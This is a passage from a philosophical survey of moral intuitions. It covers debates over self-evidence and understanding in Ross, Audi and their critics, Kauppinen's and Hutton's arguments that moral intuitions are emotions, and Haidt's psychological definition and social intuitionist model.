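A self-evident truth can also be provable, although Price said that it could not be, and Ross once said so too. Audi, for instance, counts it as self-evident that if p entails q, q entails r, r entails s, and s is false, then p is false, which any logic student could prove.

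A person can also know a self-evident truth without knowing that it is self-evident. A child may know that "better than" is transitive without having the concept of self-evidence, and a philosopher may know it while holding a theory on which nothing is self-evident. Kaspar (2022), in *Rossian Intuitionism without Self-Evidence?*, thinks that people dismiss self-evidence mainly because they overlook this. They look at a moral principle, fail to see that it is self-evident, and conclude that it isn't, when they only needed to see that it is true.

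### Competence with concepts

Ross's principles are general, but understanding might also explain responses to particular cases. In *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, Ludwig (2007) says that an intuition requires competence with concepts, which he compares to knowing a language. Children learn to apply words, usually without definitions, and end up with a skill that they would struggle to describe. When a philosopher asks whether a concept applies in an imagined case, the answer draws on this skill, and a series of such answers can help to show what the concept involves.

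Answering solely from competence with concepts such as permissibility is harder than it sounds. Someone who hears about the transplant may think about real hospitals, where the killing would probably come to light, or may say what they expect most people to say. Ludwig would not call these answers intuitions, because they draw on more than that competence. He thinks people need training to keep such influences out, and that the right answer may be far from obvious, particularly in ethics.

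Ludwig compares intuition with memory. When we say that someone remembers locking the door, we are partly saying where their present state came from. Someone who never locked the door can still seem to remember locking it. Similarly, a person can seem to have an intuition when their judgment comes from prejudice or from a theory. A feeling may typically accompany intuitions, but on this account it is at most a sign of where the judgment came from, and it doesn't justify the judgment.

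Ludwig argues that most apparent intuitions must be genuine, because someone who systematically misapplied a concept would not have that concept. But he makes an exception for words such as "gold", which people can use competently without knowing what makes something gold. If "wrong" is like "gold" in this respect, as some moral realists think, using the word competently is not enough to know which acts are wrong.

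### Why pain is a reason

Audi's favoured moral example is that burning someone with a red-hot poker would cause them excruciating pain, which is a moral reason not to do it. More generally, if an act would cause someone excruciating pain, that is a reason not to do it. This does not mean that such acts are always wrong, so a battlefield surgeon who has run out of anaesthetic can accept the claim and still amputate.

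The claim does well on Sidgwick's conditions. It is reasonably precise once we distinguish a reason from a decisive reason. It survives reflection, since even people who think the amputation is justified would see the pain as something to avoid if they could. Both utilitarians and followers of Ross can accept it, so it is consistent with most of what either side takes to be self-evident. Hardly anyone denies it except nihilists and egoists who think another person's pain gives them no reason to act.

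Audi's explanation of why understanding a moral claim can be enough to show that it is true, as Bedke presents it, is that one concept contains another. The concept of a vixen, for example, contains the concept of being female, so "Vixens are female" is analytic, or true in virtue of what the words mean. Audi thinks that there can also be containment in claims that are not analytic, which philosophers call synthetic. He suggests that the concept of a moral reason contains the concept of avoiding causing pain.

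Being female is necessary for being a vixen, so it is part of any correct definition. Avoiding pain is supposed to be sufficient for being a moral reason, but it is not necessary, because promises and debts of gratitude provide moral reasons too. No one would discover that it is sufficient by defining "moral reason", so Audi has to explain in what other sense the concept contains the idea of avoiding pain.

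Cowan (2017), in *Rossian Conceptual Intuitionism*, develops a more detailed answer on Ross's behalf. On this account, having a concept means having at least an implicit conception of when something falls under it. The person may be unable to state this conception, but it guides their judgments about cases. Anyone who has the concept of a moral reason is tacitly committed to Ross's principles, because the conception encodes them. Someone who has never considered the general claim about pain may already count pain as a reason against using the poker, setting a broken arm roughly or kicking a dog. By reflecting on these judgments, they make explicit a principle they were already following. This fits Ross's observation that people come to the principles through cases.

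Cowan develops this view and defends it against several objections, but argues that we lack sufficient reason to think it makes Ross's principles self-evident. The data are limited, and other hypotheses might explain them as well. For example, people might treat promises as mattering in themselves because their parents taught them to, even if the concept of a moral reason includes nothing about promises. Cowan also warns that anyone who insists on calling these principles self-evident may have to call many other claims self-evident too.

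Kaspar replies that the list has hardly grown, since it took seventy-four years for Ross's seven duties to become Audi's nine. This shows that intuitionists have been careful, but not that their criterion would exclude much if someone less careful applied it. Kaspar also blames Cowan's doubts on how Cowan formulates the principles. Cowan considers whether there is always an "overridable but ineradicable moral reason" to keep one's promises, which Kaspar thinks is nowhere near evident. Kaspar prefers the claim that keeping promises is right but breaking one is sometimes permitted. He may be right about promises. But the claim about pain is also about reasons, and it seems as evident as anything in ethics, so the talk of reasons can't be the whole problem.

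John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau look to the acts themselves instead of our concepts. In *Pricean Reflection* (2023) and *The Moral Universe* (2024) they revive Price's view that the understanding can grasp the natures of things. They argue that some types of act have a moral character as part of their essence, or what it is to be an act of that type. According to Bedke, one of their examples is protecting one's children from lethal danger. It is essential to this type of act that there is strong moral reason to perform it, and a person can come to see this by reflecting on what the act is. Similarly, part of what it is to cause someone excruciating pain might be that there is a reason not to do it.

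On this view, a person who denies the claim about pain may be using the word "reason" correctly but failing to see something about pain. This requires an explanation of how thinking about a type of act could reveal its essence. Apprehending a truth also differs from its merely seeming true. Nobody can apprehend a falsehood, just as nobody can see a tree that isn't there, although it can seem to them that they do. Bedke points out that people may be unable to tell the two apart by introspection. If so, they cannot use introspection to establish that their moral intuitions are apprehensions of essences.

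### Whether understanding can justify a belief

Suppose you ask someone why they believe that pain gives us a reason, and they answer, "Because I understand it." Stratton-Lake finds this answer very odd and offers an argument to explain why.

1. Whatever justifies a belief must be suitably connected to the truth of that belief.
2. For a synthetic claim, the connection has to be evidence, which is something that makes the claim more likely to be true.
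3. A person's understanding of a claim is not evidence that it is true.
4. So understanding a synthetic claim cannot justify anyone in believing it.

The third premise is plausible, because people understand plenty of false claims. Stratton-Lake makes an exception for analytic truths. The meaning of the words makes it true that vixens are female, and that meaning is what a person grasps in understanding them. But he takes the basic moral principles to be synthetic.

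If understanding does not justify these beliefs, perhaps intuition does. Stratton-Lake observes that this won't help if intuitions are themselves beliefs, as Audi originally held, because the belief that pain gives us a reason cannot justify itself. He concludes that intuitions are seemings, and he revises Audi's definition so that a self-evident truth is one that a person is justified in believing, and can know, on the basis of a clear intuition of it. On this definition, it would be self-evident that pleasure is better than agony, but not that it is right to divert a trolley from five people towards one, because he thinks an intuition about such a case falls short of giving us knowledge.

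On this definition, "self-evident" is only a label for propositions that our intuitions give us especially strong justification for believing. The justification comes from the intuitions, and Stratton-Lake recommends that intuitionists stop talking about self-evidence. Dabbagh (2018) likewise criticises Audi's notion of adequate understanding in *The Seeming Account of Self-Evidence* and treats intuition as more basic than self-evidence.

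In his 2018 paper, Audi suggests that adequate understanding is a kind of direct apprehension of what makes the proposition true, and that it tends to produce an intuition. This is a possible answer to the argument, because understanding in this sense is connected to truth, so the third premise is false of it. It would not be very odd to say, "I believe it because I understand what pain like that is." But the idea we started with, that a person needs only to understand a moral claim to be justified in believing it, becomes less attractive if "understanding" includes being aware of what makes the claim true. A sceptic who doubts that anyone has such awareness will also doubt that anyone has ever adequately understood a moral claim in Audi's sense.

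Stratton-Lake thinks that understanding is relevant. He borrows a case from Peter Markie in which you barely understand a claim and it does not seem true to you. Someone then puts a device in your brain that makes the claim seem true without improving your understanding. You are no better justified in believing it than you were before. So a seeming apparently needs the right kind of origin to justify a belief, and Audi and Stratton-Lake agree that this origin must include understanding the claim.

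### Smoking, vixens and Sidgwick

Sarah McGrath observes that it is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke. Yet this claim is not self-evident, because someone who knew nothing about what smoking does to people could understand it perfectly without being justified in believing it.

A defender of self-evidence can divide the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke into two parts. The first, that it is wrong to encourage children to do things that will seriously harm them, might be self-evident. Doctors had to discover the second, that smoking will seriously harm them. This is a good but partial answer, because an adult who sees someone offer a cigarette to a ten-year-old does not go through these two steps. The offer immediately strikes them as wrong, just as torture does, and they cannot tell from the experience that only one of these responses depends on medical knowledge.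 Understanding alone can therefore explain at most some of the responses that feel like moral intuitions.

Bedke's own objection is that rejecting a correct moral intuition need not show conceptual incompetence, as it would if moral intuitions came from competence with moral concepts. Someone who denies that vixens are female does show such incompetence. But Bedke suggests that even your most secure moral intuition is one that, it seems, someone could reject while having the relevant concepts, reflecting carefully and having nothing wrong with their mind. They might be mistaken, but not in the same way as the person who is wrong about vixens.

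The objection is most serious for Ludwig, who allows for slips, misunderstandings of the question and errors of reasoning. Sidgwick's rejection of a basic duty to keep promises was not obviously any of these. Ludwig could reply that it was not an intuition, since it came from Sidgwick's theory. Cowan's account permits a similar reply, that Sidgwick may have been tacitly committed to a principle he explicitly denied, much as a fluent speaker may follow a rule of grammar but misstate it when asked.

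If this reply is right, it also explains Anna's case. The utilitarian arguments changed her belief about the footbridge but not her concept of a moral reason, so that concept still makes the shove seem wrong to her. We should then expect such intuitions to last as long as people have the concept. Hunt's thoroughgoing utilitarian no longer has any intuition against killing one person to save five, yet he can still discuss moral reasons with anybody. He looks like a counterexample, but his case concerns an overall verdict, and Ross's principles cover only what counts for or against an act. It would be better to ask him whether the one person's death counts against the killing *at all*, and whether it would still do so if the act had the best results overall. He will surely say yes to both, since a utilitarian counts every death as a loss. Utilitarians cannot so easily accept the disputed claims,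 such as that a promise matters even when nobody would gain from our keeping it.

The broader argument from disagreement, which is not about concepts, is that if people could know certain moral truths just by understanding them, mature people who understood them would agree about them. People disagree about the principles from which intuitionists construct their theories, so those principles are not self-evident. Intuitionists have replied in several ways. In 1706, Samuel Clarke blamed the disagreement on stupidity, corruption and perverseness. Price said that intuition can be faint and obscure as well as clear. Audi can deny that people who understand a self-evident truth must agree about it, since on his definition they need not believe it.

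Intuitionists can also argue that people disagree less than they appear to. Two people may disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because one thinks that lobsters feel no pain. Two others may disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge but agree that saving the five counts in favour of it and killing him counts against it. They differ over how much each consideration weighs, which Ross never claimed was self-evident.

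This works well for the claim about pain. People who disagree about whether torture is ever justified nearly always agree that the victim's agony counts against it. It does not work for promises, because utilitarians deny that a promise has any weight of its own. Kaspar predicts that the vast majority of people would say that keeping promises is right and that breaking one is sometimes permitted. They would, and so would most utilitarians, who think that keeping promises usually has better results. Kaspar's wording gets more agreement than Ross's principle because it leaves out the part that philosophers dispute.

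Sidgwick's fourth condition therefore remains a problem for much of Ross's list. Philosophers who have thought about these principles for decades still disagree about them, and it isn't credible that one side has failed to understand the words. An intuitionist who insists that the other side lacks *adequate* understanding needs some independent sign of this, such as a case they have overlooked or an inference they cannot follow. Otherwise the only evidence for it is that they disagree.

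### A claim about origins

The understanding account is about where intuitions come from, so its defenders have been able to disagree about what intuitions are. Audi at first took them to be beliefs. Stratton-Lake notes that Audi later accepted that there are also "intuitive seemings", which a person can have without believing the claim. Audi apparently kept his definition of self-evidence. Sosa took intuitions to be dispositions to believe, also arising from understanding. Ludwig defines them as judgments but adds in a note that what matters is "not the psychological mode but how it is generated".

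A judgment's origin can still affect whether it counts as an intuition. On Ludwig's account, two people could make the same judgment about the surgeon with the same feeling of conviction, but only one would have an intuition if the other was repeating what a teacher had said. Someone who identifies intuitions with seemings would say that both had intuitions, provided the claim seemed true to both when they thought about it. This disagreement is about which states to call intuitions, and describing the states themselves will not settle it.

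Arguments about understanding also cannot show what kind of state Anna is in when the shove seems wrong to her. At most they show which moral claims a person could know without further evidence, and the claim about pain is a much better candidate than any verdict on the footbridge. The understanding account does have a real rival on the question of what produces the state. Price admitted that feelings often accompany our recognition that an act is wrong, but he held that we disapprove *because* we see that it is wrong. Sentimentalists think that our disapproval produces the judgment that the act is wrong.

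## The argument that moral intuitions are emotions

Price was writing against philosophers who thought moral approval was a kind of feeling. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume says that to sense virtue in a character is just to feel a particular kind of satisfaction on contemplating it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains, the satisfaction must come from considering the character in general, without regard to one's own interests. A soldier's delight at an enemy commander's cowardice is not approval. Hume traces the satisfaction to sympathy, by which he means catching other people's feelings, so generosity pleases us because it pleases the people who deal with a generous person.

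People sympathise more with their friends than with strangers, so they would constantly contradict one another if they judged by their first reactions. Hume thinks they correct for this by taking up a "common point of view", setting aside their own interests and considering how someone's character affects the people around that person. Unlike someone who calls a man "my enemy", someone who calls him "vicious" expects everyone listening to share the sentiment.

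But Hume also wrote that a passion does not represent anything. If he was right, disapproval cannot present an act as wrong, and it gives a person no more reason to believe that the act is wrong than a headache would. Kauppinen keeps Hume's idea that moral justification ultimately rests on feelings, but argues that feelings do represent things. His claim is only about intuitions, since he takes moral judgments to be ordinary beliefs, which people can hold without feeling anything. Anna may believe that the shove is right without feeling anything, but on his account the shove's *seeming wrong* to her is an emotion.

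### An inference to the best explanation

Kauppinen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral intuition is a seeming. The person does not choose it or infer it, it attracts them to believe a claim, and they can have it while rejecting the claim.
2. Moral intuitions often have a strong and varied emotional feel, which intuitions about logic or knowledge lack.
3. Moral intuitions can move a person to act by themselves, even against the person's beliefs.
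4. A purely intellectual seeming would not have the features in 2 and 3.
5. An emotion can have all the features in 1 to 3.
6. So the best explanation is that moral intuitions consist of emotions.

The first premise comes from Bealer, Huemer and others. Anyone who thinks intuitions are beliefs or inclinations to believe will reject it. The rest of the argument is meant for people who already accept seemings and assume that moral seemings are intellectual.

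To support the second premise, Kauppinen describes how he came to have the intuition that torture is wrong when he read about it in Holocaust literature as a teenager. The experience gripped him in a way that seeing the validity of an inference does not. Moral intuitions also differ in how they feel. The intuition that one has done wrong by paying for sex may feel quite unlike the intuition about torture. In *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation* (2013), Kauppinen adds the example of Hiroshima. He already believed that it is wrong to bomb civilians indiscriminately, even to end a just war sooner and with fewer deaths. Reading the survivors' descriptions of the burned and dying did not change this belief, but the wrongness struck him in a way it had not before, and he became more confident.

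The beggar in the rain illustrates the third premise. This time it seems to Kauppinen that he ought to give, and he also feels a pull to do it. His other example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, the escaped slave he is travelling with. Huck paddles off to do so, but Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck lies to the slave-hunters he meets. Kauppinen thinks Huck does this because turning Jim in does not seem right to him, even though he believes he ought to do it.

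But Huck may just have been fond of Jim, and fondness can stop people from doing what they think is right without anything seeming wrong to them. Kauppinen says acute discomfort at the thought of letting Jim down moved Huck to lie, which fits either reading. The beggar is a better example because Kauppinen reports both the seeming and the pull.

The fourth premise relies on two assumptions. The first is that a mental state's feel and motivating power depend on the kind of attitude it is, not on its content. Believing that it will rain and wanting it to rain, for instance, are different attitudes with the same content. The second is the Humean theory of motivation, according to which purely cognitive states, which only represent how things are, cannot move anyone to act.

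Someone who thinks moral intuitions are intellectual can accept the Humean theory and still explain the example of the beggar. Most people want to avoid doing wrong, and this desire might motivate them to avoid what seems wrong as well as what they believe is wrong. In the experiments with trays of marbles, some people chose the large tray even though they knew that the small one gave better odds. Perhaps they wanted to win and the large tray seemed to give them a better chance. If so, the seeming didn't have to motivate them on its own.

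Kauppinen's better argument is that different moral intuitions motivate people in different ways. If it seems to someone that they have done something depraved, they may want to hide from other people, but if it seems that they have acted unjustly, they may want to make amends. Shame and guilt would explain this difference, whereas a general desire to avoid wrongdoing would not. Someone who thinks moral intuitions are intellectual seemings would have to posit a separate desire for each case or say that the seeming causes the shame.

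### How a feeling can present an act as wrong

Philosophers of emotion distinguish an emotion's target from its formal object. The target is what the emotion is about, such as a bear. The formal object is the feature that the emotion presents the target as having, which for fear is danger. Fear of a harmless kitten is mistaken because the kitten lacks that feature.

Kauppinen rejects the view that an emotion such as fear is a thought about danger plus some bodily sensations. On that view, disapproval could be an intellectual seeming plus a churning stomach, and the emotion would contain the intuition rather than be the intuition. He borrows an example from Uriah Kriegel, who recalls losing his grandfather. Kriegel's grief was how he experienced the loss, not a set of sensations alongside an unfelt recognition of it. Kauppinen compares someone who represents the death as a loss without the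 feeling to a colour-blind person who believes that something is red.

Anger presents its target as offensive, but not everything that makes people angry seems morally wrong to them. Kauppinen resents people who drive below the speed limit in good weather, though he doesn't expect anyone else to resent them. When a driver cuts in front of him, he does expect others to share his reaction. On his account, this expectation makes the sentiment moral. It is a further disposition to blame people who don't blame the driver, such as a passenger who shrugs the incident off, and it doesn't depend on any authority or social rule. The expectation cannot be a *belief* that others ought to blame the driver, because moral sentiments that contained moral beliefs could not be what justifies moral beliefs in the first place.

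This condition makes Anna's case difficult for Kauppinen. She feels something when she pictures the shove, but she may be at ease with colleagues who would push the man without a qualm. If she has no tendency to blame them, his account implies that the shove repels her but does not seem *wrong* to her. He could reply that she still has the tendency, and that she would be uneasy about a colleague who cheerfully approved of the shove. This is plausible for some utilitarians. But others might insist that the shove seems wrong to them and that they feel nothing against people who disagree, and Kauppinen would have to say that they misdescribe their experience.

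Intuitions that an act is permissible are also hard to explain as emotions. Many people have the intuition that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one. No particular emotion seems to present an act as permissible, and merely failing to disapprove is not an experience. Kauppinen's higher-order attitudes offer a possible answer, since a person might feel indignant at anyone who blamed the bystander. But diverting the trolley can seem permissible before one has thought about anyone blaming the bystander.

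### Feelings that outlast beliefs

Someone can be afraid to board a plane while believing it is safe. If fear contained the belief that the plane is dangerous, this person would hold contradictory beliefs. Kauppinen uses Koksvik's argument to show that they do not, because fearing something one believes to be safe is not irrational in the way that believing it both safe and dangerous is. So the fear involves an appearance of danger, which the person can reject. If disapproval works the same way, Anna can disapprove of the shove without believing it is wrong.

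The parallel with visual illusions is imperfect, though. Nobody faults a person for still seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, but something is wrong with a person who remains terrified of a plane they know to be safe. Kauppinen describes the frightened person as "one nod away from believing a contradiction". He suggests that we hold people partly responsible for their emotions because reasoning can influence them, at least indirectly, whereas it has no effect on how the lines look.

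This commits him to disagreeing slightly with Koksvik, who says that nobody is open to rational criticism just for having an intuition and believing the opposite. On Kauppinen's account, Anna is open to some criticism, though less than if she held contradictory beliefs. That seems about right for a utilitarian who has done nothing in twenty years to bring her feelings into line with her beliefs, but it would seem wrong for a logician to whom the naive comprehension axiom still looks true. If people do judge the two cases differently, this is some evidence that moral intuitions are a different kind of state from logical ones.

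András Szigeti argues that if we can rightly overrule an emotion that persists, emotions cannot be the final authority on what is valuable. Milona (2016) replies in *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* that the same reasoning would discredit the senses. People overrule the look of the Müller-Lyer lines by relying on other perceptions, such as seeing the reading on a ruler. Similarly, a person may overrule one emotion by relying on beliefs that rest on other emotions.

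### Roeser, Tappolet and Hutton

Several philosophers hold views close to Kauppinen's. In *Moral Emotions and Intuitions*, Roeser (2011) combines the intuitionist tradition with a cognitive theory of emotions in a view she calls affectual intuitionism. On this view, someone who is indignant about the shove has thereby judged it wrong. This easily explains how emotions can be reasonable or mistaken, but people who fear safe planes are as much a problem for the view as Anna is.

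Christine Tappolet holds that emotions represent values without any judgment or even any concept of the value. In *Replies* (2024), she supports this by comparing emotions to the hands of a watch, which represent time by moving at a matching rate. Emotions also vary by degree, and fear, for instance, tends to be more intense when the danger is greater. Tappolet borrows Jacob Beck's argument that such representations do not involve concepts. People who can think that crows are black and that swans are white can recombine these concepts to think that crows are white. Pigeons can represent 38 pecks as fewer than 47, and 40 as fewer than 50, but they can't tell 38 from 40, so they evidently don't have concepts of these numbers that they can freely recombine.

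If indignation resembles a pigeon's sense of number, a child could feel it before having the concept of wrongness, but the content of the feeling would not quite be the proposition that the act is wrong. Kauppinen accepts something similar. He suggests calling the content of a moral emotion "preconceptual", and thinks it is close enough to the proposition to support believing it. His view is therefore close to that of McGahhey and Van Leeuwen, who think that many intuitions are feelings that a person has to interpret, though he and they differ over how much interpreting the person still has to do.

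James Hutton argues that moral intuitions are emotions, using cases in which people change their minds. In *Moral Experience* (2022), he uses Richard Werner's story of Fred, a utilitarian who has thought hard about slavery and concluded that it would be justified in the rare cases where it did enough good. Then Fred watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery in America, decides that slavery is obviously wrong, and gives up utilitarianism. He does not seem to have inferred this from his earlier beliefs, and he already knew how much slaves suffered.

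Hutton varies the story in two ways. In the first, Barney has Fred's beliefs and understands what the characters are going through, but he lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing as he watches. Hutton thinks Barney would probably not change his mind. In the second, Wilma reads the novel on which the series was based. She sees only words on a page, but she feels what Fred felt and reaches the same conclusion. In these cases, the moral experience occurs when, and only when, the emotion does, whether or not the person perceives the events. Hutton concludes that the experience consists of emotion.

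Hutton writes about moral experience, which he contrasts with the rational intuition of abstract principles. But Wilma is much like someone reading about the surgeon, since both respond to events they only imagine. One could object that Fred's horror might *cause* a separate state in which slavery seems wrong, and that Barney would lack this state too. Hutton answers that the horror already presents slavery as wrong, so a further state would add nothing, and that the simpler explanation is better.

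### Intuitions that nobody feels

Many people can consider a moral claim and find it compelling without noticing any emotion. Kauppinen's distinction between substantive and formal intuitions accounts for some of these cases. He accepts that formal intuitions are intellectual, so he can expect people to feel no emotion when they consider the claim that "better than" is transitive, just as they feel none about the same claim for "bigger than".

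The distinction does not help with Sidgwick's principle that any one person's good matters as much as any other's. Egoists reject this principle, so it is substantive, yet someone can find it compelling while completely calm. Kauppinen explains such cases by appealing to what Hume called calm passions, which have little noticeable feel. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream may feel delight, but may also have only a mild preference or a tendency to stop at the freezer without much feeling. Disapproval can also be heated or calm, and either way it presents the act as wrong.

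Sometimes even the calm passion is missing. Kauppinen imagines reading about the footbridge for the 468th time and feeling nothing. He says he would then no longer have the intuition, only an "intuitive attraction" to believe that the shove is wrong, which would come from the same underlying sentiment. This is consistent, but it means that moral philosophers who have taught the case for years are mostly reporting inclinations to believe. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux would say that these inclinations are the intuitions.

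Hutton considers a teacher, Mr Jaded, who can always tell when a pupil is being rude but cannot say what his judgments have in common. He used to get angry, but now he sends pupils to the headteacher without noticing any feeling. Hutton suggests that Mr Jaded may have a subtle emotion he doesn't notice, or may be reasoning from principles he cannot put into words. One could in principle test the first suggestion by checking whether his body reacts as an angry person's would.

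These replies make the emotional account harder to refute, but they also weaken Kauppinen's argument for it. His second premise was that moral intuitions have a rich feel that intellectual seemings lack. A passion so calm that people overlook it does not have that feel, and a person could hardly tell it from an intellectual seeming by introspection. The argument then has to rely on the power of intuitions to motivate.

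Kauppinen ends his paper with a possible compromise, in which intuitions about general principles are intellectual and intuitions about particular cases are emotional. This fits Sidgwick's principle and the surgeon's operation well, but it fits the claim that torture is wrong less well. That claim is general, yet Kauppinen uses it as an example of an intuition with a powerful feel. Perhaps it has that feel only when people think of particular victims, as he did when he read about them.

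### Whether the emotion comes too late

Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni argue that emotions are unlike perceptions because they always depend on a prior representation of their object. You can see that a tomato is red without first being aware of its colour in some other way, but you cannot fear a dog unless you already see it, hear it or believe that it is there. Milona and Naar, in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases*, accept this difference but ask why it should matter. To fear the dog you must first represent it, but you need not first represent it as dangerous. Likewise, a reader has to understand that the surgeon would be cutting up a man who had refused, but may not think of this as wrong until they feel indignant. Tappolet gives much the same answer.

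The objection is far more serious if an emotion depends on a prior grasp of *value*. Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin have defended views of this kind. If they are right, people are indignant about the operation because they have already grasped its wrongness, and the intuition is whatever came before the indignation. Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, finds their arguments unconvincing and cites criticisms by Jonathan Mitchell.

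Robert Roberts points out that some perceptions, like emotions, depend on earlier thoughts. People may stare at a camouflaged rabbit and see it only after someone tells them it is there. But Milona and Naar warn sentimentalists against conceding that indignation depends on earlier moral thoughts in this way. If it did, and those thoughts were already justified, the emotion would not be the original source of justification. If the thoughts weren't justified, it is hard to see how the emotion could justify anything.

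Milona and Naar therefore advise sentimentalists to start from basic emotions such as fear and anger, which people can feel without concepts of value. Indignation is not obviously basic, since Jesse Prinz holds that people need the concept of injustice to feel it. Kauppinen can avoid this problem because he analyzes indignation as ordinary anger combined with a disposition to blame those who do not share it. If that analysis fails, his account faces the dilemma.

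Ralph Wedgwood raises a different worry, that the wrongness of an act does not cause anyone's emotion. Milona and Naar imagine a mother who sees other children push her son into the mud. Her perceptions and her disposition to get angry seem to fully explain her anger. They reply with an analogy to sight. When you look at a round jar from different angles, different patterns of light reach your eyes, yet you see a round opening each time, and its roundness causes your experience by way of the light. Similarly, the mother would have been just as angry if the children had taunted her son about his height. Both scenes give her reason to protect him, so this reason may cause her anger by way of what she perceives.

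But nothing like this can be true of the surgeon and footbridge cases, because they are imagined and nobody has been wronged. Milona and Naar think it would be a mistake to treat emotions about imagined cases as illusions, since indignation at an imagined act of cruelty would then always be inappropriate. They suggest that basic emotions evolved to respond to certain signs of value whether a person sees, remembers or only imagines them. For sentimentalists who adopt this suggestion, the evidential standing of thought experiments depends on a hypothesis about evolution.

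Kauppinen needs less, because he denies that emotions are literally perceptions, on the grounds that values do not cause them. He relies on the principle, which also appeals to defenders of intellectual seemings, that people have some justification for believing what appears to them to be so unless they have reason to doubt the appearance. This principle covers imagined cases without any special hypothesis. However, Milona and Naar point out that justification is not enough for knowledge, so a sentimentalist who gives up the causal connection needs another explanation of why it is not just luck when emotional appearances are right.

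Philosophers have recently considered how people might correct their emotions. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, accepts that emotions often mislead, but argues that people can still gain ethical knowledge from them if they learn to notice when an emotion does not fit its object. Tappolet thinks people learn this mainly by comparing their own reactions at different times and by comparing them with other people's.

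### Whether the emotion follows the intuition

In a 2012 interview, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described how he thinks about assisted suicide. He imagines lying wounded on a battlefield while enemy troops with a terrible reputation approach. He begs a medic for morphine, and the medic refuses because God forbids it. Scanlon says he would be angry, and he gets similarly indignant when a state forbids people to help him die.

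Kauppinen quotes this as a rare case of a philosopher acknowledging that his intuitions are emotional. Price would have said that Scanlon sees that the medic has no good reason to refuse, and that this makes him angry. Both descriptions fit everything that Scanlon reports. The rival view also has recent defenders. *Feeling Good* treats moral intuitions as intellectual seemings, and emotions as separate, perception-like states that work with them.

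The influence of emotions on moral opinions also doesn't settle whether moral intuitions are emotions. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, observes that everyone accepts this influence, since someone who envies a colleague, for instance, will easily find fault with them. A defender of intellectual seemings can say that envy makes the colleague's behaviour seem worse, just as tiredness might.

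Kauppinen has a modest reply and a bold one. The modest reply is that even if some moral intuitions are intellectual, others are emotions, because a moral emotion presents its object as wrong, as an intuition does. This seems right if his account of how emotions represent things is right.

The bold reply depends on what wrongness is. Danger is a risk of harm, which exists whether or not anyone is afraid, so a thing can seem dangerous to someone who feels no fear. Being funny, by contrast, is a tendency to amuse people. Someone with no sense of humour can believe on good authority that *The Simpsons* is funny, but it will never *seem* funny to them. Kauppinen suggests that wrongness may be like funniness. Perhaps an act is wrong if and only if anyone who took up the common point of view would endorse disapproving of it, unless there was a sufficient excuse. If so, an act could seem wrong to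 a person only if they disapproved of it.

Price would reject this view of wrongness, and Kauppinen doesn't try to establish it in the paper. Even a philosopher who accepts it might doubt the last step, because a person can apparently have the impression that an act deserves disapproval before disapproving of it, or while too exhausted to feel anything.

Hutton's 2024 paper weakens his own argument from simplicity, which is another way to rule out a separate seeming. In it, he discusses George Orwell's essay about a hanging, in which Orwell watches the prisoner step aside to avoid a puddle and suddenly sees how wrong it is to cut a healthy life short. Hutton hypothesizes that a stab of guilt changed Orwell's visual experience, so that he literally saw the hanging as wrong. He concedes that this is less simple than his earlier account, but says that arguments from simplicity should not be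 given too much weight, because complex interactions between processes are common in the brain. If guilt can produce a visual experience of wrongness, it might also produce an intellectual seeming.

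## What experiments on fast and slow moral judgment measure

Psychologists who run experiments on moral intuitions usually use the term for judgments that people make quickly and without knowing how they reached them. Bealer, Audi and Kauppinen are trying to describe the responses that moral philosophers use as evidence. The experiments can help decide between accounts of those responses only if some of the quick judgments are also responses of this kind.

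### Haidt's definition

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Jonathan Haidt, 2001) defines a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment". The judgment includes a feeling for or against something, and the person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Someone who instantly disapproves on hearing of the surgeon's plan has an intuition in this sense. Haidt's definition differs in several ways from Huemer's, which is that an intuition is an intellectual seeming.

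| | Haidt's moral intuition | Intellectual seeming |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of state is it? | A judgment, at the moment it enters consciousness | A conscious state distinct from belief |
| How does it arrive? | Suddenly | At once or after long thought |
| What must be absent? | Any awareness of having reasoned | Dependence on inference from other beliefs |
| Where can it come from? | Any process the person doesn't notice, including perception | Thinking about the claim |
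| How does it feel? | Good or bad, liked or disliked | The claim seems true; no emotion is needed |
| Does it justify belief? | The definition leaves this open | Yes, according to most defenders, unless there is reason to doubt it |

A person who infers something unconsciously meets Haidt's condition about reasoning but fails Huemer's. Koksvik and Haidt also describe different feelings. When someone considers the claim that torture is wrong, Koksvik would count the valence as positive because the claim seems *true*, but in Haidt's sense it is negative because the person disapproves of torture.

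Haidt does not use the word "intuition" consistently. Haidt defines an intuition as a judgment appearing in consciousness, but elsewhere in the article says that intuitions *cause* moral judgments, and describes a person who feels a flash of revulsion at incest and so knows that it is wrong. Haidt's view is a version of the doxastic account if the intuition is the judgment, but closer to Kauppinen's if it is the revulsion. Haidt doesn't have to choose, because the article's main claim is that conscious reasoning usually doesn't produce moral judgments, and this doesn't depend on which reading is right.

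### The social intuitionist model and the two systems

Haidt calls this view the social intuitionist model. Suppose a friend tells you that Robert has mistreated her. You disapprove of Robert immediately, and then look for arguments to support what you already think. Haidt compares the ordinary moral reasoner to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. You may give your arguments to other people, but Haidt thinks they persuade mainly by triggering new intuitions in the listener. Your friend's disapproval may also have influenced you without any argument. Less often, you reason your way to a judgment that overrides a weak intuition, or you imagine yourself in Robert's place and form a new intuition that conflicts with the first.

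Much of the evidence in Haidt's article comes from research on other topics, such as first impressions and persuasion. He presents the model as a plausible alternative to rationalism, not as an established fact.

The model relies on psychologists' distinction between two groups of mental processes. System 1 processes are fast, automatic and effortless, and people are aware only of the results. System 2 processes are slow and deliberate, take up attention, and include steps that people can observe in themselves. A fluent reader uses System 1 to understand a short sentence and System 2 to check a long proof.

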